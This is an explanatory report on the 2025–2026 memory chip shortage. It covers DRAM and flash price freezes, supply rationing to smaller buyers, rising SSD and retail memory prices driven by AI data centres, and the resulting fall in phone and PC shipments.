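
Memory makers kept shipping DDR5 throughout, but in autumn 2025 several of them stopped quoting prices for it for between a week and about a month. They then sold most of what they had to their largest customers, and smaller buyers received much less than they ordered. By September 2026, the companies that supply shops with memory were receiving notices of even tighter supply.

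### The price freezes of autumn 2025

Press reports from that autumn often confuse halts in price quotes, new orders and shipments. A maker that halts price quotes won't name a price for new business, but it still delivers what customers have already bought. A maker that halts new orders turns buyers away at any price but still fills existing orders. Only a halt in shipments immediately cuts off customers who already have a contract.

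Micron paused its DRAM and NAND flash quotes for a week in mid-September 2025, shortly after SanDisk raised its NAND prices by 10%, according to *Micron halts NAND and DRAM quotes after SanDisk price hike* (NewMaxx, 2025). In early October, South Korean and American makers suspended new quotes to business customers for about a week to see how buyers would react before reopening bidding, according to *Korea, U.S. DRAM Giants Reportedly Halt Pricing for a Week* (TrendForce, 2025). The makers also cut how long their quotes stayed valid from a full quarter to less than a month. Adata and Team Group stopped quoting memory module prices for the first time since 2017.

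Samsung stopped setting DDR5 contract prices in October 2025 and put off new ones until mid-November, according to Han's *Samsung delays DDR5 contract pricing to mid-November as spot prices triple* (3 November). Two days later, The Asia Business Daily's *DRAM 'Panic Buying'... Samsung Also Postpones Price Negotiations* reported that SK hynix and Micron had also postponed price talks. TrendForce's *DRAM Quotes Reportedly Shift to Monthly as Samsung Largely Halts Contracts* (2025) described the other makers only as waiting to see what happened. Some suppliers still gave quotes, but very few deals closed in October.

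The freeze pushed prices up because buyers who needed chips immediately had to use the spot market. On 4 November, a 16 Gb DDR5 chip cost an average of $16.13 there, compared with an October contract price of $8.70. The Asia Business Daily also reported that makers were selling less stock on demand and steering customers towards supply contracts lasting several months. PC Gamer relayed a claim that Samsung's delay caused a 25% price rise in one week, though spot prices had already been climbing fast for two months. Micron's shares rose 4.5% and SanDisk's 6.6% on the news, according to Reuters' *US memory chip makers' shares rise* (2025).

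By mid-November, sales had resumed at higher prices. Tech Wire Asia (2025), citing Reuters, reported that a 16 GB module cost $135, up 50%, and a 128 GB module cost $1,194.

Memory makers kept shipping DRAM during the pause, although some reports made it sound like a complete stop. The industry's DRAM revenue more than doubled between the third quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, which could not have happened if shipments had stopped. Wccftech wrote that companies had "stopped taking more DDR orders", but the DIGITIMES report it cited was about prices. TweakTown repeated a claim that Korean makers were "completely out of stock". Stocks were very low. Simon Chen, Adata's chairman, said that memory makers had only two to three weeks' worth left, instead of the usual two to three months (Han, *Historic memory shortages across DRAM, NAND, SSD, HDD, says Adata chairman*). But factories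 were still producing chips every day, which the makers had already promised to customers.

The clearest halt in new orders was further down the supply chain, where some Japanese shops that build PCs to order stopped taking orders in late 2025 for the rest of the year. They were struggling to finish the PCs they had already sold and could not buy new parts at consistent prices, according to Tom's Hardware.

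### Who gets memory first

Chen said in autumn 2025 that memory makers supply AI servers first, then general-purpose servers, then PC brands and then phone brands. Everyone else, including module makers such as Adata and the shops they supply, competes for what remains. Module makers used to compete with one another for chips, but now they were competing with cloud companies whose orders were many times larger.

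Even priority customers could not count on receiving their full orders. Tobey Gonnerman, the president of the chip distributor Fusion Worldwide, told Reuters in November 2025 that many of the largest server makers accepted they "won't get nearly enough product". Samsung said it could fill only 70% of its DRAM orders, according to PC Gamer. Distributors and smaller device makers received 35–40% of what they ordered that autumn, according to 3DTested. Some customers double-ordered, so these percentages exaggerate the shortfall, but that does not explain why small buyers received about half the share that Samsung's customers did on average.

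Memory makers earn more from data centres, but turning other customers away is still awkward. Chey Tae-won, the chairman of SK Group, said in November 2025 that customers SK hynix failed to supply might be unable to "do business at all", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025).

By March 2026, about 100 large buyers could still secure supply, while more than 190,000 small and medium-sized companies competed for the rest, according to a DIGITIMES report summarised by Tom's Hardware. The large buyers included cloud companies, leading carmakers, Apple, and Samsung's phone business.

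Small buyers could not easily turn to other suppliers either. In the second quarter of 2026, China's CXMT earned more from server memory than from phone memory for the first time, according to TrendForce's *DRAM Industry Analysis* (2026), so it was moving towards the same customers as the big three. The 8 July issue of TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2026) found that Taiwanese makers were adding too little capacity to fill the gap in "consumer DRAM", TrendForce's category for the memory in products such as televisions and routers. TrendForce expected the contract price of consumer DRAM to rise much faster than that of server DRAM.

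### Crucial, rationing and hourly prices

On 3 December 2025, Micron announced that it would close Crucial, the brand under which it had sold memory and drives to consumers for 29 years. It kept supplying shops until the end of February 2026. Sumit Sadana, the company's chief business officer, said the aim was to "improve supply and support for our larger, strategic customers in faster-growing segments" (Micron, 2025). Micron still sells modules under its own name to businesses.

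Shops had started rationing a month earlier. In Akihabara, Tokyo's electronics district, one shop limited each group of customers to eight items. Another allowed each person two drives or laptop memory modules and four pieces of memory, with a higher limit for anyone buying a whole PC, according to Tom's Hardware's *Japanese PC shops limit SSD, HDD, and RAM purchases to prevent hoarding*. The Japanese retailer PC Ones listed most of its desktop memory on backorder and sold the rest one unit at a time. Newegg and Amazon in the United States still seemed to have plenty of DDR5, according to PC Gamer's *A Japanese retailer is now restricting PC memory purchases*.

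American shops changed how they set prices. A Micro Center store covered its DDR5 price tags and told customers to ask the staff for the day's price. HotHardware's *Wild RAM Market In 2025 Sees MSRPs Disappear* noted that shops were mostly still selling stock they had bought before the increases. They were charging what it would cost to replace that stock.

By March 2026, some quotes to businesses were changing by the hour. A small company that could not order immediately and pay upfront risked a much higher price within minutes. Samsung, SK hynix and Micron had also adopted hourly pricing and were asking for prepayment more often, according to Club386's *DRAM prices are now reportedly increasing by the hour*. Hourly pricing probably had little effect on the largest customers, since they negotiate by the month or quarter.

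Larger customers faced a different uncertainty. Tom's Hardware reported that Samsung and SK hynix had begun replacing fixed-price contracts with shorter ones that let the suppliers adjust the price after delivery. If a buyer takes delivery of chips at a provisional $30 each and the market price has reached $35 by the agreed date, the buyer owes another $5 per chip. Under the old contracts, a buyer could lock in a low price for many months.

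### July to September 2026

In summer 2026 buyers resisted price rises, and the makers do not seem to have repeated their price freeze. The Chinese phone brands Oppo and Vivo rejected Samsung's price offer for the third quarter, although the increase was modest compared with those in the first half of the year, according to TechNode (2026). Talks on other contracts slipped into August because buyers and sellers could not agree, according to the 5 August issue of TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2026). Spot trading was thin for the same reason. Rejecting an offer can delay a price rise, but phone memory was so scarce that Oppo and Vivo had little hope of finding it cheaper elsewhere.

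On 31 July, *Memory shortages deepen as prices climb into the second half of 2026* (Han, 2026) reported that DRAM lead times, the gaps between order and delivery, were also lengthening.

Module makers faced the prospect of even tighter supply in 2027. Chia-Kun Chang, chief executive of the Taiwanese module maker Apacer, warned in July that the supply of DRAM chips to module makers could fall by more than 70% that year. Apacer had built up $383 million of memory and was raising another $124 million to secure more, according to *DRAM chip supply to module makers could drop by more than 70%* (Uko, 2026). Suppliers told Transcend, another Taiwanese company, that supply could be tighter in 2027 than in 2026, according to *Transcend warns memory shortage could extend through 2027* (Han, 2026). In mid-September, Gerry Chen, who runs Team Group, said that module makers had received notices about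 their supply.

Team Group's contracts do not supply enough chips, so it buys the rest on the spot market at 30–50% above the contract price, according to TechSpot's *TeamGroup warns the memory shortage has not reached its peak yet* (2026). The company is best known for selling memory to PC owners, but it now earns most of its revenue from businesses. Consumers' share of revenue fell from 75% in the first three quarters of 2025 to 35% in the same period of 2026, while businesses' share rose from about 24% to 64%.

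These warnings deserve some caution, because module makers profit when customers fear a shortage. They buy chips, hold them for weeks or months and sell them at the new price. Adata and Team Group had record revenue in August 2026 and were building stocks for 2027 (Han, 2026, *Adata, Team Group post record August revenue*). In the third quarter, Team Group made an operating profit of NT$4.5 billion on revenue of NT$10.1 billion (about $312 million), a margin of 44%. Still, Apacer would probably not raise $124 million to buy memory if it expected chips to become easier to get.

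### Which buyers did the October warning concern?

Han reported on 27 October 2026 that industry sources expected DRAM supply from leading makers to shrink by 30–50% for the next two to three quarters (*DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*). This forecast almost certainly refers to supply for module makers and other buyers without long-term agreements.

Total DRAM output is growing, so the shortage cannot refer to a fall in total output. IDC (2025) forecast that DRAM supply would grow by 16% in 2026, and Micron expects growth of just over 20% in 2027. Chiang (2026) reports that Sigmaintell, a Beijing consultancy, also expects DRAM capacity to expand in 2027.

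A cut that large is hard to believe, even across all buyers outside data centres. Suppose makers produce 100 units of memory and 51 are HBM and server modules, the share TrendForce estimates for 2026. At Micron's growth rate, output would reach about 115 units after three quarters. If the other buyers' 49 units fell by 30%, to about 34, data centres would have to take 81 units, nearly 60% more than before. If the other buyers' units fell by half, data centres would have to take almost 80% more. Data centre demand is growing fast, but probably not by that much in three quarters.

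The cut is much more plausible if it applies only to a small group of buyers. If module makers and other buyers without agreements normally receive 10 of the 100 units, a cut of 30–50% moves only 3 to 5 units to larger customers. The warning would also fit with the notices that module makers received in September and with Apacer's forecast. *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad* (Herbst, 2026) reports that Gerry Chen expected the worst of the shortage to last until mid-2027, which is roughly the same period.

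### Why DDR4 has cost more than DDR5

Older generations of memory are normally cheaper than newer ones because they are slower and makers have already paid for the machines that produce them. During this shortage, however, DDR4 has often cost more per bit than its successor, DDR5.

In October 2025, the contract price of an 8 Gb DDR4 chip was $7, or about 88 cents per gigabit. A 16 Gb DDR5 chip cost $8.70, or 54 cents per gigabit, so DDR4 was about 60% more expensive per gigabit. By September 2026, contract prices had risen to $3.25 per gigabit for DDR4 and $3.00 for DDR5, and the difference had shrunk to 8%. The gap was similar on the Shenzhen spot market on 5 August 2026, when DDR4 cost $2.75 per gigabit and DDR5 cost $2.50, based on chip prices in TrendForce's *Germany DDR5 Prices Near 5X YoY in August* (2026).

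DDR4 became expensive first because its supply fell faster than demand. Simon Chen said that the three big makers would produce little DDR4 beyond their existing contracts and would not convert the equipment back, and he expected DDR4 to stay scarce for two years. Many customers cannot switch away from DDR4 quickly. An industrial equipment manufacturer, for example, may use the same circuit board for a decade.

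Despite the high price of DDR4, Apacer's chief executive said in June 2026 that the big makers' move away from DDR4 was irreversible, according to DIGITIMES's *Apacer targets industrial memory demand as DDR4 shortages drive profits through 2027*. One reason is that DDR4 sells for only 8% more per bit than DDR5. It is made with older processes that fit fewer bits on a wafer, so a DDR4 wafer probably still earns less than a DDR5 wafer. The price gap narrowed mainly because data centres made DDR5 scarce too, while DDR4 got no cheaper.

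### Prices in shops

In September 2026, a 32 GB DDR5 kit cost on average more than four and a half times as much as a year earlier. The retail prices in the table include tax in some countries but not in others.

| Product | Period | Retail price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Corsair Vengeance 32 GB DDR5 kit, Newegg | July to November 2025 | $91 to $183 |
| Goodram 32 GB DDR5 kit, Ukraine | Early September to autumn 2025 | $125 to $203 |
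| DDR5 kits, German price index | July 2025 to August 2026 | Up 386% |
| 32 GB DDR5 kits, average | September 2025 to September 2026 | Up 363% |
| 32 GB DDR4 kits, average | September 2025 to September 2026 | Up 294% |
| 64 GB DDR5-6000 kits, average | September 2025 to September 2026 | $240 to $1,300–1,400 |
| Cheapest 128 GB DDR5 kit (two 64 GB modules), Japan | Previous survey to early August 2026 | ¥272,580 to ¥299,800 |

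The Newegg prices come from TweakTown, the Ukrainian ones from Novyny.LIVE's *PC RAM prices soar globally*, the German and Japanese ones from TrendForce, and the averages for the year to September 2026 from Burke and colleagues. In August, the German index stood at 486% of its starting level. This 386% increase is close to the 363% increase that Burke and colleagues found.

Much of the rise in shop prices probably came early. At the average rate of increase in shops, a 32 GB kit that cost $100 in September 2025 would have cost $463 a year later. HotHardware found a 32 GB Corsair Vengeance kit selling for more than $390 before the end of 2025. Shop prices in Shenzhen rose only modestly in the first half of 2026, but then jumped by about 13–14% in one week in August.

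Prices have risen the most for large kits. In Japan, some smaller kits became cheaper in early August 2026, while kits with two 64 GB modules kept getting more expensive. One DDR5-6000 kit of that size rose by ¥44,400, or 16%, between surveys. High-capacity kits were also especially scarce in the United States. These kits use the densest modules, and people who want them for workstations or home servers have few substitutes.

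Retail prices may not have caught up with chip prices. A 64 GB kit typically contains 32 DDR5 chips of 16 Gb each. At the September 2026 contract price of $48 per chip, the chips alone would cost $1,536, more than the $1,300–1,400 shoppers were paying for the finished kit. Module makers and shops were probably still selling memory they had bought at lower prices, and some may pay less than the published contract price. If older stock is the main reason, retail prices will keep rising for a while even if chip prices stop rising.

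## Why did enterprise SSD prices rise too?

SSDs store data in NAND flash, a different chip from DRAM, yet TrendForce expected enterprise SSDs to cost about four and a half times as much at the end of 2026 as in mid-2025. AI data centres were buying far more storage just as hard disks, the cheaper alternative, ran short. Flash makers had cut production during a slump in early 2025, and the largest of them also make DRAM and favoured it when they invested.

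### How far flash prices rose

Enterprise SSD contract prices rose by about 35% in the second half of 2025. In August 2026, TrendForce projected a further rise of 235% over 2026. At those rates, a drive that cost $1,000 in mid-2025 would cost $1,350 at the end of that year and about $4,500 at the end of 2026. Server DRAM was on track to reach about six times its mid-2025 price.

TrendForce forecast a record 53–58% increase in enterprise SSD prices for the first quarter of 2026. Its *Enterprise SSD Contract Price 3Q26* (2026) reports that the increase had slowed to 20–25% by the third quarter because makers were supplying more and buyers were resisting higher prices. In October, TrendForce expected a larger rise in the fourth quarter, but in November it cut its fourth-quarter forecast for flash as a whole. The 235% figure predates both the October and November forecasts, so the final figure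 could differ.

The next table covers flash of all kinds. Each figure is a TrendForce forecast of the change in contract prices from the quarter before.

| Quarter | Flash contract prices | Date of forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | Up 5–10% | September 2025 |
| First quarter of 2026 | Up 55–60% | February 2026, raised from 33–38% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | Up 70–75% | March 2026 |
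| Third quarter of 2026 | Up 10–15% | July 2026 |
| Fourth quarter of 2026 | Up 8–13% | November 2026, cut from 15–20% |
| First quarter of 2027 | Down 0–5% | November 2026 |

The second-quarter figure comes from TrendForce's *AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26* (2026), and the last two from Evertiq's *NAND flash prices set to fall in 2027 as Chinese cloud firms* (2026). At the midpoint of each range, flash prices rose about 3.4-fold over 2026, somewhat less than conventional DRAM prices did. The first forecast in the table was far too low for some products. TrendForce's *NAND Flash Wafer Supply Tightens Further* (2025) reports that contract prices for some flash sold on uncut wafers rose by more than 60% in November 2025 alone.

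The wholesale price of a 1-terabit flash chip rose from $4.80 in summer 2025 to $10.70 that November, according to the head of the SSD company Phison, cited by Computer Weekly. A year later, a chip of that capacity cost $24.90 even after a 19% fall, according to TechSpot's *NAND flash prices fell 20% in the last two weeks* (2026). A 1 TB drive needs eight of these chips, so if both sources mean the same type of chip, the cost of its flash rose from about $38 to $86 and then to $199.

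Shop prices rose less. Burke and colleagues found that between September 2025 and September 2026, the average price of a 2 TB SSD rose by 137% for NVMe drives, the fast type in most new PCs, and by 183% for drives with the older SATA connection. They paid $390 for a 4 TB Samsung 990 Pro in 2024, and the same model cost $1,100 in September 2026, an increase of 182%, although they give it as 254%.

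### What AI systems keep on SSDs

Developers store a model's training text, images and video on drives, and the AI chips read this data in batches. Hard disks are slow when the batches draw on scattered files, because a mechanical arm has to move to each new place on the disk. SSDs have no moving parts, so they avoid this delay.

During training, operators also save regular copies of the model's state, called checkpoints, so that a hardware fault does not destroy weeks of work. A checkpoint for a model with 70 billion weights typically takes up about 1 TB, so hourly checkpoints would fill 240 TB in ten days if the operator kept them all. Saving also has to be fast because the AI chips may have to wait until it finishes. One hard disk, writing roughly 0.25 GB a second, would need more than an hour to save 1 TB, while a fast SSD would need a few minutes. Real systems spread the work over many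 drives.

By late 2026, the main reason for buying enterprise SSDs had shifted from training AI models to running them, according to TrendForce research that 蘇 reports. AI agents look up and temporarily store far more data than simple chatbots. Many search a vector database, which represents each document as a list of numbers so that software can find passages with a similar meaning. These databases can grow too large to keep in DRAM at a reasonable cost.

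SSDs can also hold key-value caches, the stored results that let a model continue a conversation, when DRAM is full. The 42 GB cache of a 128,000-token conversation with Llama 3.1 70B takes three seconds to read from an SSD that delivers 14 GB a second. Recalculating it would take an Nvidia B200 nearly eight seconds, even at the chip's top speed. Expensive DRAM gives operators another reason to use SSDs this way, so the DRAM shortage probably adds to SSD demand.

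It is unclear how much each use contributes. TrendForce expected these uses, together with ordinary business storage, to increase demand for enterprise SSDs, measured in bits, by more than 80% in 2026.

### The hard disk shortage and QLC flash

Cloud companies keep most of their data on hard disks, which cost much less per gigabyte than SSDs. In September 2025, TrendForce's *NAND Flash Prices to Rise 5–10% in 4Q25* reported that hard disks were scarce and delivery times were getting longer. Cloud companies quickly moved orders to SSDs. Before this shift, flash prices had been expected to be stable in the fourth quarter.

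Even a small move from hard disks to SSDs can strain the flash market. Suppose a cloud company keeps 85 units of data on hard disks and 15 on SSDs. If it moves 5% of the hard disk data to SSDs, it needs 28% more SSD capacity.

Most of these orders were for QLC flash, which stores four bits in each cell. Its full name, "quad-level cell", is confusing because each cell has sixteen possible levels of trapped charge, not four. A drive reads the bits by measuring which level the charge is at. The three-bit type, TLC, needs only eight levels, but QLC stores a third more data in the same number of cells, which makes each gigabyte cheaper.

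The sixteen levels are close together, so the drive has to set and measure the charge more precisely. This makes QLC slower, especially for writing, and it wears out after fewer rewrites. These drawbacks matter little for training data or a document archive, which a system writes once and reads many times.

QLC also saves space and electricity. In 2025 cloud companies were asking for SSDs of more than 120 TB, each of which can replace about four 30 TB hard disks. TrendForce's *Inference AI Driving Structural Shifts in High-Capacity Storage* (2025) described makers hurrying to get large QLC drives approved as replacements for hard disks. A year later, QLC was the main source of growth in American cloud companies' SSD orders, according to 金融界's *机构：受益于北美市场需求持续上调 Enterprise SSD第四季价格预估将持续上行* (2026).

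High flash prices have since made the switch much less attractive. By July 2026, the price gap had widened so much that QLC drives cost 15 times as much per gigabyte as hard disks, which TrendForce saw as a threat to QLC's long-term growth. Buyers who chose flash because they could not get disks have good reason to go back when they can, but disks may stay scarce for years. Western Digital, one of the three large makers, has an agreement with a major customer through 2029 and is discussing others that would last until 2031.

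### Why flash makers were unprepared

Flash makers had been losing money because phone and PC sales were weak, and cut production in the first half of 2025. By September, suppliers had less than a healthy stock of enterprise SSDs, so they had little to sell when the cloud companies' orders arrived.

Samsung, SK hynix and Micron make both DRAM and flash, and have to divide cleanroom space and money between the two. In November 2025, TrendForce expected the industry's investment in flash to grow by only about 5% in 2026, to $22.2 billion, compared with 14% for DRAM. It expected Samsung and SK hynix to reduce or limit their spending on flash, while Micron planned a large percentage increase. Kioxia and SanDisk, which share factories and make no DRAM, planned to spend 41% more.

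The difference between Kioxia and Samsung suggests that DRAM profits drew investment away from flash. By February 2026, orders for flash far exceeded what factories could make, but manufacturers were still converting flash lines to DRAM because they expected DRAM to earn them more.

### The DRAM inside an SSD

An SSD's controller moves data to spread wear evenly across the cells, so it needs a map of where everything is. Most enterprise SSDs keep that map in DRAM. A common design uses a 4-byte entry for every 4 kilobytes of data, or about 1 GB of DRAM for each terabyte of flash. An 8 TB drive built this way needs eight 8 Gb DDR4 chips. At contract prices, those chips together cost about $11 in March 2025 and $220 in October 2026. Very large drives often map data in bigger blocks to save DRAM.

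A DRAM shortage can delay SSD production as well as raise its cost. In July 2026, it was limiting the supply of small, high-performance enterprise SSDs, according to TrendForce's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026). Demand for SSDs also pushes up DRAM prices. *Enterprise SSD shortage lifts DDR4 8Gb 3Q26 contract prices* (Han, 2026) linked the two that same month. By October, SSD makers were the main source of new demand for the older DRAM chips that also go into televisions and routers.

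### Why flash may get cheaper before DRAM

In July 2026, TrendForce's *NAND Flash Supply Growth to Outpace Demand in 2027, Easing Supply Constraints* (2026) estimated that flash supply would fall 4–5% short of demand that year and forecast that the shortage would ease in the second half of 2027. By November, TrendForce expected the turning point sooner, in the first quarter of 2027. It expected prices for every type of flash product to be falling from the second quarter, which may be why TechSpot dates the decline from then. According to GeekRadar's *Why SSD flash could get cheaper a year before RAM does* (2026), TrendForce's main forecast is that contract prices for conventional DRAM will start falling only in early 2028.

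Flash makers can increase output more easily than DRAM makers. They stack flash cells in layers, and each new generation has more layers, so a wafer holds more data. Changing from three bits per cell (TLC) to four (QLC) adds up to another third. DRAM cells hold only one bit each, and HBM is taking a growing share of DRAM wafers. TrendForce expects flash supply, measured in bits, to grow by 25–30% in 2027, while Micron expects just over 20% for DRAM. Flash makers are also investing again, with spending forecast to rise by 26.7% to $29.9 billion in 2027.

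Chinese companies matter more in flash than in DRAM. Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC) was the world's third-largest flash supplier in the second quarter of 2026, with 14% of shipments, according to Counterpoint figures in *내년 메모리 시장 엇갈린 전망…낸드값 하락·D램 공급 부족* (권, 2026). TrendForce expects Chinese suppliers to produce nearly 19% of the world's flash bits in 2027 as their new equipment starts up.

Demand for flash also depends more on consumers. Phones and laptops account for nearly 40% of it, and their makers are selling fewer devices and putting less storage in each one. A laptop brand that switches from a 1 TB drive to a 512 GB one halves its flash purchases even if it sells as many laptops as before.

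The forecast was brought forward because Chinese cloud companies cut their orders for 2027. They could not get enough AI chips, had large stocks of memory and were competing fiercely on the price of AI services. North American companies took most of the server DRAM this freed up. They also ordered more SSDs, but not enough to make up for the Chinese cuts.

Prices were already weakening in November 2026. *NAND prices face pressure as end demand freezes in 4Q26* (Han, 2026) reports that suppliers said they could not raise flash prices any further after about 18 months of increases. Spot prices had recently fallen by more than 20% as distributors tried to clear their stocks.

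Even if flash prices fell in 2027, they would still be high by past standards. TrendForce forecasts flash revenue of $419.3 billion in 2027, up 29%, according to IT之家's *TrendForce下调2027年存储器产值预估，DRAM合约价下半年有望持平* (2026). If sales volumes grow as fast as supply, the average price in 2027 will be about the same as in 2026. Because prices rose so much during 2026, that average is roughly a fifth below the price in the fourth quarter of 2026, but it is still more than two and a half times the price in late 2025.

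### What could keep flash scarce

A rapid spread of AI agents could use up the extra supply, because agents need fast storage. TrendForce thought in July that this might bring the market back close to balance. Better software could offset some of this demand. Nvidia and Google have both developed ways to compress key-value caches, which would reduce the space they need on SSDs and in DRAM.

Chinese cloud companies could also start buying again, depending on how fast they use up their stocks and whether China eases its restrictions on buying foreign AI chips. In the United States, several large data centres planned for 2028 still need approval, and local opposition is growing.

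Forecasts for this market can go out of date within weeks. On 21 September 2026, 金融界 reported TrendForce's view that fourth-quarter SSD orders could exceed the third-quarter peak. Less than two months later, TrendForce was forecasting a surplus. Some of the earlier demand came from buyers who stockpiled SSDs in mid-2026 while server makers were short of processors.

Flash makers could also cut production again, as they did in early 2025. In November 2026 most were still going ahead with their investments, though YMTC had slightly reduced its expansion plans.

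## What has the shortage done to phones, PCs and other devices?

Phone and PC makers are selling far fewer devices at much higher prices, and phones under $200 are disappearing fastest. By autumn 2026, memory and storage made up nearly 40% of what HP, one of the three largest PC makers, paid for the parts in a computer, up from 15–18% a year earlier.

### How memory costs reach the price of a PC

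HP's cost figures combine memory with storage, which is mostly NAND flash, although news reports often attribute the whole share to memory. In February 2026, HP's chief financial officer, Karen Parkhill, expected memory and storage to reach 35% of costs that year (Channel Dive, 2026). In November, she put their share "closer to 40 percent" for the quarter that ended in October (Alspach, 2026, *HP’s AI PC, Memory, New CEO Updates*).

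The change in the share understates the increase in cost, because the total bill grows too. Suppose the parts for a PC used to cost $500, with memory and storage making up 16% of that, or $80. If the other parts still cost $420 but memory and storage are now 35% of the bill, memory and storage cost $226, 2.8 times as much as before, and the bill has risen 29% to $646. At a share of 40%, memory and storage would cost $280, 3.5 times as much as before, and the bill would be $700, up 40%.

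The calculation assumes that the cost of the other parts and the amount of memory in each PC have not changed. If HP fitted less memory in some models, the price per gigabyte rose by more than 3.5 times.

A PC maker can absorb the extra $200, pass it on to customers or change the product. HP has done some of each. It tries cheaper designs and suppliers before raising prices, and the first result was the $699 OmniBook 5 laptop (Ehsan, *HP Earnings*, 2026). Its PC division's operating margin still fell to 3.0%, from 5.8% a year earlier (24/7 Wall St., *HP (HPQ) Q4 2026*, 2026).

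The division's revenue rose by 14% to $11.8 billion in that quarter although it shipped 29% fewer units, according to Xinhua's *HP quarterly revenue rises 9.3 pct, profit falls* (2026). Revenue per PC was therefore about 61% higher than a year before. That overstates the price rise for any given model, because business customers bought more premium machines and the division also sells services and accessories. Among consumers, revenue fell by 7% and units by 31%, so revenue per PC rose by about 35%, which is probably closer to the increase shoppers would notice.

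At those margins, the operating profit of HP's PC division still fell by about 40%, from roughly $600 million to $350 million.

HP's supply contracts evidently secured its memory chips without fixing their price. On its February earnings call, HP (2026) told investors it had long-term agreements covering its memory needs for the whole financial year. The same day, Parkhill, its CFO, said memory prices had doubled from one quarter to the next, according to CRN's *HP CFO*.

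### The fall in phone shipments

The research firm IDC expected 2026 to be a nearly normal year for phones, then cut its forecast four times in nine months. Its latest forecast is slightly better for 2026 but much worse for 2027.

| Date of IDC's forecast | Phone shipments in 2026 | Average price in 2026 | Phone shipments in 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 December 2025 | Down 0.9% | $465 | – |
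| 26 February 2026 | Down 12.9% | $523 | Up about 2% |
| 26 May 2026 | Down 13.9% | $550 | Down 1.1% |
| 26 August 2026 | Down 16.7% | $581 | Down about 3% (calculated) |
| 2 December 2026 | Down 14.0% | About $585 (calculated) | Down 12.6% |

The first row comes from a release by Popal, Reith and Scarsella (2025), as reported in TelecomLead's *Global smartphone shipments to decline 0.9% in 2026* (2025) and EMSNow's *Worldwide Smartphone Market to Grow 1.5% in 2025* (2025). IDC had previously forecast growth of 1.2%, so its first cut changed the forecast from growth to decline. The next three rows come from Popal and Jeronimo (2026), IDC's *Worldwide Smartphone Market to Decline 13.9% in 2026* (2026), and Popal, Jeronimo and Reith's *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* (2026). The last row comes from Gangwar's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (2026).

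The December forecast is for the average price to rise 28.7% in 2026, up from the 27.6% forecast in August. The price is then expected to rise another 16.5% in 2027, to $682.

IDC now forecasts a smaller decline in phone shipments for 2026, but this does not mean that the shortage has eased. IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that some phone makers raised their production plans because they expected parts to be even scarcer in 2027, so they may be making some phones meant for 2027 early. Between August and December, IDC added about 34 million phones to its 2026 forecast but cut 72 million from its 2027 forecast, so the total for the two years fell.

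Phone shipments fell 22.0% to 255.3 million in the third quarter of 2026, the worst quarter on record. Memory for phones cost about 350% more than a year earlier, the same increase that Counterpoint's figures imply for DRAM as a whole.

In its latest forecast, IDC expects phone makers to ship 953 million phones in 2027, a quarter fewer than in 2025 and the first annual total below a billion since 2012. Counterpoint expects a smaller drop, with shipments about 19% below their 2025 level in 2027 and still 14% below it in 2028, according to GeekRadar's *Why a 6% smartphone rebound would still leave shipments below 2025* (2026).

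### Why the cheapest phones suffer most

China Daily (2026), citing IDC, reported that memory makes up a larger share of the material cost of a cheap phone than of an expensive one. At Counterpoint's average prices, a gigabyte of DRAM cost about $3.40 in the third quarter of 2025 and $15.20 a year later. The 4 GB in a basic phone would have gone up by $47, from $14 to $61, which is nearly half the price of a $100 phone. The 12 GB in an expensive phone would have gone up by $142, about a seventh of the price of a $1,000 phone. Phone makers pay different prices from these averages, which include HBM, and the example leaves out flash storage, but the proportions would be similar.

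Makers of cheap phones also have very little profit to absorb the increase. They cannot remove much memory either, because a phone with too little can barely run current apps, so many are dropping their cheapest models. In 2025 the industry shipped 173 million phones priced under $100. Shipments in that price range fell by almost 60% in the second quarter of 2026, and Popal and colleagues expected them to fall faster in the second half of the year.

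Shipments of phones under $200 will fall from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027, according to GeekRadar's *IDC cuts its 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by about 105 million* (2026). IDC's previous forecast for 2027 was 285 million, which Gangwar mistakenly gives for 2026. The fall of 353 million is larger than the fall in the whole market, so IDC must expect shipments of phones above $200 to grow by about 5%. Some of those will be models that used to cost less than $200.

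As cheap phones disappear, the average price rises even if no individual phone costs more. Suppose phones under $200 sell for $120 on average and all others for $700. In 2025, 42% of phones cost less than $200, which would make the overall average about $456. IDC forecasts that this share will fall to 19% in 2027, which would raise the average to $590, an increase of 29%. IDC expects the actual average to rise by about 50% over those two years. At these assumed prices, more than half of that increase would come from the smaller share of cheap phones. IDC also expects every major brand to raise its prices by 10–30%.

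Phone shipments are expected to fall most in poorer countries because they buy the most cheap phones. In May, IDC forecast that 2026 shipments would fall by 23% in the Middle East and Africa, 19% in Central and Eastern Europe, and 14% in Asia outside China and Japan, compared with 6.3% in North America. About 60% of the phones shipped to North America early in the year cost more than $800, and many buyers in rich countries can spread the cost over several years without interest.

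For a household that lives on $200 a month, an extra $50 for a phone is a week's income. Many such households have no computer, so the phone is their only way to use the internet. Some will keep an old phone longer or buy a used one, which shipment figures don't count, so the number of people who go without a smartphone should rise by much less than the fall in shipments suggests.

IDC's analysts think phones under $100 will be permanently uneconomic. That depends on memory never getting cheap again, which seems a bold assumption because memory prices have collapsed after every earlier boom.

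### PC shipments

IDC expects PC makers to ship 255 million machines in 2026, 13.9% fewer than in 2025, and 227 million in 2027. That would be the lowest total since 2005, according to TechSpot's *PC shipments are headed for their lowest level since 2005* (2026). In February, IDC (2026) had forecast a fall of 11.3% for 2026 and no further fall in 2027.

As with phones, higher prices have made up for the lost sales. In March, Ubrani and Reith (2026) expected the value of the PC market to grow by 1.6% in 2026, to $274 billion. IDC now expects PC prices to rise by another 15.7% in 2027. HP expects the number of PCs sold to fall in 2027 while the market's total value stays about the same.

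PC shipments fell most steeply in the third quarter of 2026. IDC put the fall at 20.1%. Gartner, another research firm, put it at 22.4%, to 55.4 million PCs, and said PC prices now fully reflected the higher cost of memory and storage (Gibson, 2026, *PC shipments fall to Q1 2023 levels*).

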